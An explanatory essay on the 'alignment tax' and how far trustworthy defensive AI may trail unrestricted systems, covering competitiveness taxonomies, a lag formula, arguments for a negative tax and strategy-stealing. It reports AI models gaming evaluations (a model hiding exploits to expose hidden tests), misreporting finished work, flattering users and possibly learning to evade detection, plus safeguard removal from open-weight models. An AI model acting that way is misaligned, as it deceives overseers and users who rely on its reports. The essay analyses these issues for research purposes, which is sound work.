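# The alignment tax and how far trustworthy defensive AI trails unrestricted systems

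## What the alignment tax is and how it becomes a lag

The alignment tax is the extra cost of an AI system that reliably does what its overseers want, compared with the best system anyone could build without that requirement. Some authors call it the "safety tax". The cost can be money, time or a drop in performance. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, notes in its entry on the term that the word "tax" can mislead readers into thinking only of money.

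The tax matters most where one AI system has to compete with another. A bank or hospital that uses AI to protect its network will want a system it can trust. In practice, this means a system that its developer has aligned, that has safeguards against misuse, and that works under human oversight (trustworthy defensive AI). Attackers have no such requirements, and neither does an AI system that has started working against its own operators. If meeting these requirements reduces performance or takes time, defenders may have to use a weaker system than the ones they face. A natural way to measure this lag is the number of months since the best unrestricted system was only as good as the one defenders can use today. The lag is negative when defenders are ahead.

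### Where the idea comes from

The earliest work that the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists under the term is *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. It compares two projects with similar computing power and the same ideas about how to make AI capable. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

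His reasons come from ordinary engineering. The careful team builds extra components for transparency and monitoring, tests for longer, rejects quick designs it cannot inspect, and keeps people in the loop, which limits how fast anything can run. He pointed to NASA, which has produced nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. These are analogies, and nobody had measured an aligned AI project against a reckless one. But the argument doesn't depend on alignment being a deep problem, because a property that is easy in theory can still take 50% more time to get right on the first try.

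*AI alignment landscape* introduces a 2019 talk in which Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. The tax applies only to alignment, as a summary for the Alignment Newsletter under that post points out. A system that is trying to do what its overseers want but is bad at it has a competence problem. In this scheme, much of policy work is a way of making society better able to bear the tax.

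The alignment tax could in principle fall anywhere between two extremes, which the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject calls No Tax and Max Tax. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. The entry describes the likely tax as somewhere in between, which leaves its size largely open.

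Christiano sees two ways to deal with whatever tax remains. Companies and governments can accept it, spending the extra resources and holding a system back until someone has aligned it. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding ways to align existing ones with fewer resources. A smaller tax is also easier to accept. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, he guessed that society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. *Desiderata for AI alignment* sets a stricter target for research, that the share of resources going to alignment should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. He worries that nobody can use an alignment technique that takes many resources unless others do too, because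 whoever accepts the most risk will then build the most efficient system.

The Arbital essay allows one exception, which matters a lot for defence. A safety-conscious project with a large enough lead can run safe but inefficient AI and still stay ahead. If its AI is ten times less efficient, a job that might have taken a week takes ten weeks, which is a problem only if a competitor is close behind.

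In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the tax can vary with a technology's capability, and he plots the safety investment needed at each level. Some problems are "once-and-done". Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals and now take almost no investment to apply. Computer security needs continuing investment because each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes for attack. He expects most technologies to show a mixture of the two patterns, typically with a peak in required investment before it settles at a lower level. A claim like "the tax is 10%" is therefore incomplete without the capability level at which it holds.

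### Performance, money and time

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, separates three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

The performance tax is the drop in what the system can do. If a pretrained model scores Z on some capability and the more aligned version scores less, the difference is the tax on that capability. Leike would rather express it in computing power: how much more compute does the aligned model need, when it answers, to climb back to Z? If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on one task in ten, the tax is 30%, because it makes three additional attempts on 10% of tasks. (Leike's post gives 40% for this example, which counts the original attempt as an extra.)

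The development tax covers researcher time, compute and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that the tax for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of that expense did not depend on the size of the model.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 it was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model in three months by reusing data and code. He did not expect that saving to last indefinitely, because models will at some point do work that people struggle to evaluate, and the old pipeline won't align those models.

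Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already drawn similar distinctions by asking what a given contest rewards. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives before them or not much later. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses only two categories. Performance competitiveness concerns the finished product, while training competitiveness concerns whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method "without completely throwing away that lead".

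| What the developer or operator gives up | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished system | Performance tax | Performance competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
| Money, compute and staff time | Development tax | Cost competitiveness | Training competitiveness |
| Calendar time | Time-to-deployment tax | Date competitiveness | Training competitiveness |

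The rows line up well, except that operators can use extra compute to recover lost quality. This turns a performance loss into a running cost, so the same tax can fall in the top row or the middle one depending on whether they do.

Leike measures a system against an unaligned version of itself, while Kokotajlo measures it against whatever rivals actually exist. A developer with a heavy tax can therefore stay competitive if it started far enough ahead, and one with no tax can still lose. So the size of the tax alone can't settle whether defenders trail attackers. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* suggests that a safety-conscious group needs to expect more than a year of lead because alignment adds development time.

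Whether delay, price or performance matters most depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines a scenario in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that scenario, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable at half the price. In a slow economic competition over decades, the same delay would matter little, and price and quality would decide the outcome. He also describes a long political struggle in which the best AI adviser is worth having at almost any price. In defence against an attacker who is already at work, timing and performance seem to matter more than price, though price might matter more to a hospital with a small security budget.

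Research papers mostly use "alignment tax" in the performance sense, but their measurements can't be converted into one another. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) applies the term to capabilities that degrade under alignment. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) subtracts a model's accuracy after post-training (all the training that follows the initial pass over text) from its accuracy before. On its test of linguistic ability across 101 languages, where guessing scores 50%, the loss was 9.47 percentage points for the largest Gemma 4 model and 1.02 for the largest Qwen 3.5. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) counts how often the unaligned model's answer is judged more helpful. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) departs from the performance sense and measures how far pushing a model towards one value shifts its other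 values.

A before-and-after comparison of this kind also has an unrealistic baseline. Someone attacking a hospital would not choose a model straight out of pretraining, because such models are hard to steer. Leike reports that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even with worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. The attacker would realistically use a model trained just as much to be useful but not at all to be safe. Subtracting post-trained accuracy from base accuracy attributes the whole effect of post-training to alignment, including the effect of training that even a reckless developer would do.

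### Alignment, safeguards and oversight

One of Leike's examples of a performance tax is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It launched with stricter safety mitigations than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. That difficulty came from limits on requests, which are separate from the character of the underlying model.

Alignment, in the narrow sense, concerns the model's own dispositions. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) defines it as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intends. Safeguards are trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs that limit what users can get out of the model. Oversight is the monitoring, review and human approval applied while the model works.

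Suppose a hospital's security team asks an AI system to write an exploit against one of the hospital's own servers, to find out whether the server is vulnerable. If the model declines because the request resembles an attack, safeguards are blocking the team's work. If it writes the exploit but has to wait for a person to approve each step on a live machine, oversight is slowing the work. If it reports that a patch works when it never ran the test, that is an alignment failure, which neither a better filter nor a more permissive one would fix.

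The boundaries are somewhat blurred, because a trained refusal is itself a disposition, which developers instil with much the same methods as honesty or helpfulness. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "safeguards" for measures at every stage, from training through deployment to monitoring afterwards. That usage suits a reader who wants to know how many layers of protection stand between a model and a disaster. It is less useful for estimating the alignment tax, since the layers add to the tax in different ways and a developer can remove one and keep the others. For instance, a company can give vetted hospitals a version that refuses less without making the model any less honest.

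Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, makes a related distinction in *Giving AIs safe motivations* between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling the options available to it. Alignment works on the motivations, and oversight works mostly on the options.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues against relying on alignment progress to eliminate the cost of oversight, because nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require. It also argues that because developers align models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, training may reward whatever keeps raters inattentive once they have grown so. This objection is weaker against alignment methods that don't depend on human approval, but the paper expects a move towards AI-generated feedback to weaken human correction further.

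### Three kinds of unrestricted system

Defenders can face an unrestricted system for three quite different reasons, and the head start they enjoy is different in each.

A user may have removed the restrictions, which is easiest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on such models, notes that others can fine-tune them (train them a little further) to bypass the built-in safeguards, and that developers cannot contain them after release. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also found misuse of these models harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Models that stay on their developer's servers are safer from tampering, but in tests that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards around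 half of the time when they had ten attempts.

A developer may also have never added restrictions. This is the corner-cutting project that Yudkowsky described, and it could as easily be a careless company as a hostile state. It has no alignment tax. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that solving the problem, as he defines it, would not guarantee that cautious developers could keep pace with extremely incautious ones. He calls that stronger condition "fully competitive safety".

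The remaining possibility is that the system acts against its own operators. Writers usually discuss this as loss of control. The international report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), defines that as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* treats it as a matter of degree, since a chatbot that gets around a guardrail technically qualifies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This case matters for the lag because the adversary may be the most capable model in existence, and its developer has no lead over a model it built itself.

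### Turning the tax into months

The pieces so far are a loss of capability, a wait, and a head start. To add them up they need a common unit, and months will do:

L = G/g + D − H

L is the lag. G is the capability lost by making a system trustworthy, in points on some index of what AI systems can do. The frontier, the best capability anyone has reached, rises by g points a month, so G/g is that loss expressed in months of progress. D is the delay, in months, before defenders can use the system. H is the developer's head start, in months, over the best unrestricted system.

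The formula comes from comparing two systems on the same day. The defenders' system is D months of progress behind the newest model and scores a further G points lower. The best unrestricted system is H months behind the newest model. If progress is steady at g points a month, the gap between the two systems is G + g(D − H) points, and dividing by g gives the lag L in months.

This example uses invented values to show the arithmetic. Suppose trustworthiness lowers capability by G = 2 points and the frontier gains g = 1.25 points a month, so the loss equals 1.6 months of progress. Defenders wait D = 1.5 months, and the developer is H = 4 months ahead of the best unrestricted rival. The lag is then L = 1.6 + 1.5 − 4 = −0.9 months, so defenders are nearly a month ahead even with the full alignment tax.

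If the attacker runs the frontier model itself without safeguards, either because someone stole a copy or because the model is acting on its own, H is zero and the lag becomes 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.1 months, even though the tax is the same. Even a training method that cut the performance loss to zero would leave defenders 1.5 months behind, because they would still be waiting for access.

An attacker who jailbreaks the public release falls between these cases. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the attacker also waits 1.5 months, H is 1.5, and the lag is 1.6 months. The lag may be shorter, because a jailbroken model still lacks any capability it lost in safety training.

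Faster frontier progress can put defenders behind, even though it shrinks the alignment tax when measured in months. If g doubles to 2.5 points per month, the two lost points are worth only 0.8 months. But if the rival in the first example stays five points behind, its distance in time shrinks from four months to two. The six-week delay doesn't change, so the lag is 0.8 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.3 months, and defenders who were ahead are now slightly behind.

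Some costs fit the formula badly. Money has no term of its own, but it enters when a defender can't afford the extra compute that would make up for a performance loss (so G stays positive), or when a shortage of staff lengthens D. Oversight that slows a system in use counts towards G only if the index measures work done per day, and most tests of AI models don't. The formula also describes a single moment and holds g constant, so it leaves out the possibility that a small cost now slows later progress and makes the lag grow. Real values are hard to find, especially for H, which depends on systems whose owners may not publicize them.

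The choice of index probably matters most. A model could lose two points on a general index but refuse half of a security team's requests, and a G of two would then badly understate what the team has lost. For defenders, G has to be measured on the tasks they do.

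## The case that the tax is small or negative

In the formula for the lag, G is the capability that a developer gives up to make a system trustworthy. Some researchers think G is close to zero, or even negative, which would make the trustworthy system more capable. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued for the negative case in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). It proposed that an AI system could be more capable "by virtue of its alignment properties", which would be better than No Tax, the outcome that the Alignment Forum treats as the best possible.

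AE Studio's proposal assumes that financial incentives will keep developers building more powerful systems whatever safety researchers do. If so, a safety technique that has no alignment tax only removes a reason to avoid it, while one that improves the product will spread even to developers who don't care about safety. In the best case AE Studio imagines, researchers find a method that eliminates the risk of human extinction and improves capability so clearly that nobody can compete without it.

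### Safety methods that make better products

AE Studio's main example of alignment work that improved performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF made models less toxic and less willing to help with dangerous requests. It also made them much better at following instructions and holding a conversation, and GPT-4 is far more useful than the base model it came from. All the leading developers then adopted RLHF, including some that AE Studio suspects hardly care about alignment, because a model without it could not compete.

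Anthropic reported something similar in its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. In the passage that AE Studio quotes, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability with this training, and larger ones gained it. The paper concludes that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". If that is right, alignment should get easier as models grow, though AE Studio notes that nobody knows how far the trend extends.

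Adam Gleave (2025), of the non-profit FAR.AI, drew advice for researchers from this history in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*. He pointed out that more and more developers, in several countries, are at or near the frontier, and that people who want to misuse AI will go to whichever model is most vulnerable. He wants safety techniques to be so good that everyone would choose them even without widespread international regulation. No law requires RLHF, but a developer that skipped it would be at a disadvantage.

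Techniques of this kind are sometimes called "alignment windfalls". A windfall is an investment that a company expects will both help align very powerful AI and improve its finances within 3 to 12 months. A tax also helps with alignment but hurts the company's finances over the same period. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, benefits from a windfall because it breaks research tasks into small steps that a person can inspect. Its customers stake their reputations on the results, so the transparency is much of what they pay for. Regulators can create more windfalls by making careless approaches expensive, and buyers can do so by rewarding safety, as they did with Volvo's cars.

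This test measures profit, and a technique can pass it while still reducing performance. An assistant that is slower because it shows its working is more profitable if customers like to see the working. But a hospital using it to keep up with an attacker would still have a slower assistant.

In 2025 AE Studio took the argument to American policymakers. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) compares alignment to the F-16. Military leaders thought the fighter's advocates were naive to want a light, agile aircraft instead of a heavily armed one, but it went on to beat heavier rivals and sell around the world. AE Studio has made the same argument with solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. Both comparisons support the claim that an apparent sacrifice can become an advantage. They also show a difficulty for defenders,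 because an aircraft that any air force can buy gives none of them a lasting advantage.

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, supports the comparison with ten studies in which techniques often described as safety measures improved performance. In one, a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers made those answers more helpful, harmless and honest. In another, models trained to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones matched the mathematical reasoning of models trained on far more data.

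Going by Rosenblatt's summaries, though, four of the ten papers report gains on maths, common-sense or planning problems, and only two mention harmlessness as a result. A developer with no interest in safety would want the maths gains just as much. Another of the ten, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, starts from the premise that RLHF reduces a model's capabilities. It proposes averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF to keep more of the original capability.

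Rosenblatt accepts that not every technique has a negative tax. He claims only that there is enough evidence to reject the assumption that safety always imposes a tax, which seems right. He also wants governments to offer computing credits, grants and preferential contracts to firms that adopt good alignment methods. Firms would need less encouragement if those methods were already profitable, but he expects early spending to make the unprofitable ones cheaper. AE Studio has a stake in this argument because it works on neglected approaches to alignment and is asking for public funding for them.

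### What alignment researchers think

The 2024 essay came partly out of a survey reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company reached about 125 alignment researchers with current grant funding through posts on two online forums. About 70% disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found.

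This is weak evidence about the size of the tax, because a researcher can think that alignment work is worth doing even if it speeds up AI, and still expect aligned systems to perform worse. AE Studio first interpreted the answers differently, as meaning that capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work would add little to it. More than 60% of the respondents also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

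### Misbehaviour as a loss of capability

Another argument for a low tax doesn't depend on any particular technique. An AI system that cheats or misreports its work is less useful to its operator, so fixing the misbehaviour also adds capability that the operator can use.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes users who think their work is going well, especially on tasks that are hard to check, and later discover that the AI helped much less than it had seemed to. Current systems often don't disclose their own cheating, even when the user would obviously want to know. Gleave says that AI companies have put significant effort into stopping their coding agents from cheating, because cheating makes the agents less useful, but that his own engineers still run into it frequently. He thinks a lot of people would prefer a slightly less capable model that doesn't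 lie about whether it has finished a task. But buyers can't easily compare models on this kind of honesty, so the market rewards it less than it could.

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found it hard to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The test estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

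METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. On another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends enormously on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
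|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The largest is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data at all for several of the most informative long tasks. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

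If OpenAI had trained out the cheating and changed nothing else, the model would have made honest attempts at the tasks where it cheated, and some would have succeeded. Its time horizon would probably fall somewhere between the first row and the last. The gain from honesty could therefore be very large or close to nothing, and METR's data can't narrow it down. The 71-hour estimate is about six times the standard one, but its lower bound of 13 hours lies well inside the standard estimate's interval. The 270-hour figure isn't a fair measure of the model's true ability, since it gives full credit for answers the model got by cheating. METR judged, partly from other benchmark scores, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

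This kind of misbehaviour hurts attackers less than defenders. Someone who wants a hospital's patient database can check whether they have it, and won't mind if the AI used forbidden means to get it. A defender who asks for a patch has to find out whether it works, and a false report could leave the vulnerability open for months. Honesty is therefore probably worth more to defenders. But an honest model only removes a disadvantage that fell mostly on them, and doesn't put them ahead of an attacker with the same model.

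Fixing the cheating may also reduce capability. *We need to RL less* attributes the cheating to how much reinforcement learning developers now use to teach programming and other skills. It argues that they reward completed tasks so heavily that models do whatever they think the grader will score well. If that is right, the obvious remedy is to train less hard for capability, which would be a positive tax. Human feedback can cause problems too. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the flattery of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had to roll back an update that had made the flattery much worse.

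Commercial pressure also works only on misbehaviour that somebody notices. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to evade detection.

### What a reckless developer can copy

The main objection came from readers in the comments under the 2024 essay. One agreed that alignment and capabilities often advance together, but thought that calling the tax literally negative stretched the definition. For example, a developer might script an AI agent to check, before each action, whether it will work, what it will cost and whether it is ethical. The first two checks make the agent better at its job, and the third takes a little extra time. A developer who leaves out the ethical check keeps the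 whole gain and saves that time.

The commenter thought the same was true of RLHF. If a developer told the people rating a model's answers to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, the model would probably be no less capable, and users who complain about refusals might find it better. Developers do build such models. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained purely to be helpful, found it totally amoral. OpenAI also gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards.

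Another commenter thought it was easier to use RLHF to train a better spambot than to train a moderator that removes spambots from a website. Someone could train the spambot by having people rate how human its messages look and how much they make the reader want to buy.

AE Studio accepted part of the objection, agreeing that a technique developers can point at either goal doesn't have an inherently negative tax. But it argued that with other techniques the improvement in capability is "an integral part of how the technique functions". It gave RLHF as the best example, saying that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than its reluctance to use offensive words.

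That is true, but it doesn't answer the point about copying. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters reward. The procedure made GPT-4 useful, and the choice of what to reward made it less harmful. A reckless developer can use the same procedure and reward different behaviour. In the same discussion, AE Studio was careful not to claim that RLHF's protection is hard to remove.

Researchers can also use the overlap to present ordinary capabilities work as safety work, which AE Studio calls "safetywashing" and considers a real concern. *What just happened?* is more critical and argues that the alignment community failed to stop the boundary between the two kinds of research from eroding.

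A few techniques look harder to separate from their safety benefit:

- **Reliability.** Following instructions and reporting results honestly are both alignment properties and useful skills, so nobody can remove the safety part and keep the rest. However, the reliability serves whoever runs the system. An attacker wants an AI that does as it's told just as much as a hospital does.
- **Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning.** AE Studio credited this method for the gains of OpenAI's o1, which was both more capable than earlier models and about four times better on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using it for o1. In any case, a developer can reward correct steps without rewarding safe ones.
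- **Training data that demonstrates good values.** One commenter suggested large synthetic datasets, which developers have commercial reasons to produce anyway. A reckless developer could produce the data and leave out the values.
- **Concern for others.** AE Studio is most excited about AI that takes other people's interests into account in its own decisions, as it thinks human brains do.

Only the last could disadvantage an attacker, because the safety property itself would produce the capability. One commenter argued that an agent pursuing one goal will always do worse at it if it must also serve another. Rosenblatt replied that designers should make other people's interests part of the agent's own goals, and that many social skills may depend on this. If he is right, an attacker who removed the concern for others would lose those skills too. But this is still a hypothesis. Human fraudsters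 seem to understand their victims well enough without caring about them, and AE Studio wrote in 2024 that no robust technique with a negative tax existed in practice.

### When the tax is negative against an attacker

The disagreement is mostly about the baseline, and a little algebra makes this clear. Start with an untrained model. Let S be the capability that it gains from safety research, p the cost of the parts that only the trustworthy system carries (such as refusals), and k the share of S that an attacker can also get, from 0 to 1. The defenders' system gains S − p and the attacker's gains kS, so the capability that defenders give up by comparison is:

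G = p − (1 − k)S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety research adds S = 10 points and the extra parts subtract p = 1. The untrained model has none of that gain (k = 0), so compared with it the tax G is 1 − 10 = −9, which is large and negative. AE Studio makes this comparison between GPT-4 and its base model. An attacker who can copy the whole gain has k = 1, and G is then +1, even if S is 100. Defenders come out ahead only if the attacker misses more than p/S of the gain, or 10% in this example.

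The same reasoning explains why the commenter thought the tax couldn't be lower than zero. A developer who doesn't have to build a trustworthy system can still build one if it performs best, so with the same knowledge and resources, they can never do worse than a developer who has to.

The size of k depends on the adversary. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and strips out its refusals gets nearly all of S, so k is close to 1. It is also close to 1 for a model that turns against its operators, because the model keeps whatever made it capable. A careless company or hostile state that trains its own model can copy any published method, including RLHF. It might lag on methods that leading developers keep secret, or lack the money and skilled staff to use them well, but those gaps come from the developers' lead, not from the safety property.

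For the tax to be negative against an attacker, a technique's capability gain would have to disappear when someone removes the safety property, and the property would have to survive further training meant to remove it. The gain would also have to appear on the tasks where attackers and defenders compete, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and it would have to exceed p. None of the techniques that AE Studio or its commenters proposed has been shown to meet all of these conditions.

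The incentive argument holds even when k is 1. AE Studio replied to another commenter that a sufficiently powerful technique would draw developers who only want the most capable AI away from methods that offer similar gains without the safety. That could reduce the number of careless developers, which Gleave also wants, since he says that for many risks we are only as safe as the least safe model. It would do less to stop people who deliberately remove a finished model's restrictions.

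## The case that the tax grows when systems compete

Competition can turn a small alignment tax into a large one when attackers have moves that defenders can't or won't make. Two equally capable AI systems can then get very unequal results, and fiercer competition makes those moves worth more. Attackers can also copy much of what makes a trustworthy system capable, but copying can help defenders too. If defenders can do whatever works for their opponents, competition shouldn't make the tax much larger.

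Paul Christiano's 2019 strategy-stealing assumption, if true, would make competition harmless. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

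### Why competition might do no harm

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a two-player game where both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, then act as the second player and use that method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The first player doesn't need to learn the method by watching the second, because it is open to both.

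In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group uses whatever strategy works best for the AI. Because all 100 players start equal and follow the same strategy, each expects 1% of future influence, and the 99 groups together expect 99%. They could do better by joining forces to shut the AI down.

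The 99% is an average over possible outcomes. If a single player ends up with everything, the people have a 99% chance of keeping the whole future and a 1% chance of losing all of it. Averaging makes this risk of catastrophe equivalent to giving up 1% of the resources for certain.

The assumption is most plausible for plans that gather resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way. The assumption is less plausible for plans that depend on how many people share your values. Working mainly with like-minded people brings larger gains when there are many of them, so a minority can't copy a majority's plan of this kind, though the reverse is possible.

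The argument needs at least three premises:

1. A plan for reaching one fixed goal converts into an equally good plan for gaining flexible influence.
2. Conflict doesn't destroy what the two sides are fighting over.
3. An aligned AI finds plans as well as an unaligned one does.

Christiano had no clean argument for the assumption. He treated it as a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail, but still thought it was mostly true. Some readers thought the same list showed it was mostly false. The mathematics doesn't settle the matter. The result for 99 groups comes from Jessica Taylor, who studied games in which the players' gains always add up to the same total. One of her theorems covers only a very specific kind of game, and the other assumes a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies in advance.

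The assumption is also less useful to defenders than it seems, because it is about gaining influence, and a hospital mostly wants to avoid losing its patient records. Copying a ransomware gang's plan might make the hospital some money, but it wouldn't protect the records. Defence often requires a different kind of work. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, used mathematical proof to rule out large classes of attack, which has little in common with finding one flaw and exploiting it. So defenders need a different plan that is as effective as the attacker's, and one may not exist.

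When the assumption fails, the alignment tax may or may not be the reason. One way to tell is to imagine the defender replacing its trustworthy AI with the best unrestricted one. If the defender's disadvantage disappears, alignment caused it. If it disappears only when the defender also ignores the law, obeying the law caused it. If it remains even then, it comes from an advantage of attack that any defender would face.

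### Plans that people can't copy

Christiano lists several ways the first premise could fail, many of which arise because people are involved. An aligned AI has to keep people alive, both because they want to live and because it needs them to find out what else they want. An AI whose only goal is paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives the example of an AI making the atmosphere unbreathable, so that people have to spend enormous amounts on sealed environments to survive. Machines have weaknesses too, since they depend on complex infrastructure. Christiano thinks people could, at the extreme, go into storage and have their AI revive them later, though he doubts this would ever be necessary.

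This advantage comes from being the attacker. Anyone protecting people, including an unrestricted AI, would have the same weak point.

Persuasion is different because, if an AI takes its goals from what one person wants, an attacker can change that person's mind instead of defeating the AI. Similarly, a fraudster today who can't fool a hospital's AI might fool the employee who approves its actions. The person who sets the AI's goals could stop talking to anyone outside a tightly controlled setting, but most people would find that a very large sacrifice. Some of this vulnerability is part of the alignment tax, because an AI that ignored its overseers would give an attacker nobody to manipulate, though nobody could correct it either.

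Some goals are also easier to pursue or spread than others. It might be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of a subtle one. Christiano considers this more important than human fragility because it matters before anyone has powerful AI. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on his post, groups several items from the list in this category. AI systems and institutions are easier to build when people can easily check whether they are achieving their goals, and groups coordinate more easily around simple goals.

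Differences in how easily goals can be checked could directly raise the alignment tax. "Keep the hospital safe without disrupting patient care" is much harder to check than "steal this database", and so harder to train an AI to pursue. If training for the database goal takes fewer resources, the defender needs more resources than the attacker to get an AI of the same quality. But a careless defender who trained an AI on a crude version of the hospital goal would get an AI that defends less well, so dropping alignment wouldn't recover the whole difference.

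Christiano worried less about some other items. One is that later generations will have different values, which he is inclined to accept, since every generation has taken over from an earlier one in the same way. Another is that many people care mostly about the near future, which would give an AI that cares only about the distant future more influence over it. He thinks this would be a one-time gain for the AI, but Dai replied that people could lose much of the future's potential value even from a one-time gain.

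### Threats and first strikes

Conflict can destroy what the two sides are fighting over. If 99% of powerful agents want X and 1% want Y, the 1% could threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this tactic, because threatening to destroy the world doesn't help agents who already own almost all of it. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem is, but he could imagine it being a big deal.

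Reckless agents have a similar advantage, since they can use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious ones avoid. Christiano thought this mattered less, because causing extinction by accident is much harder than causing it on purpose. Wei Dai pointed out that some people might want extinction, for example to end all suffering, and Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage.

Dai later gave a small example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Players A and B value the possible outcomes like this:

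| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and has a button. If A presses it, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. A can also surrender, which gives player B the win, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both players pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

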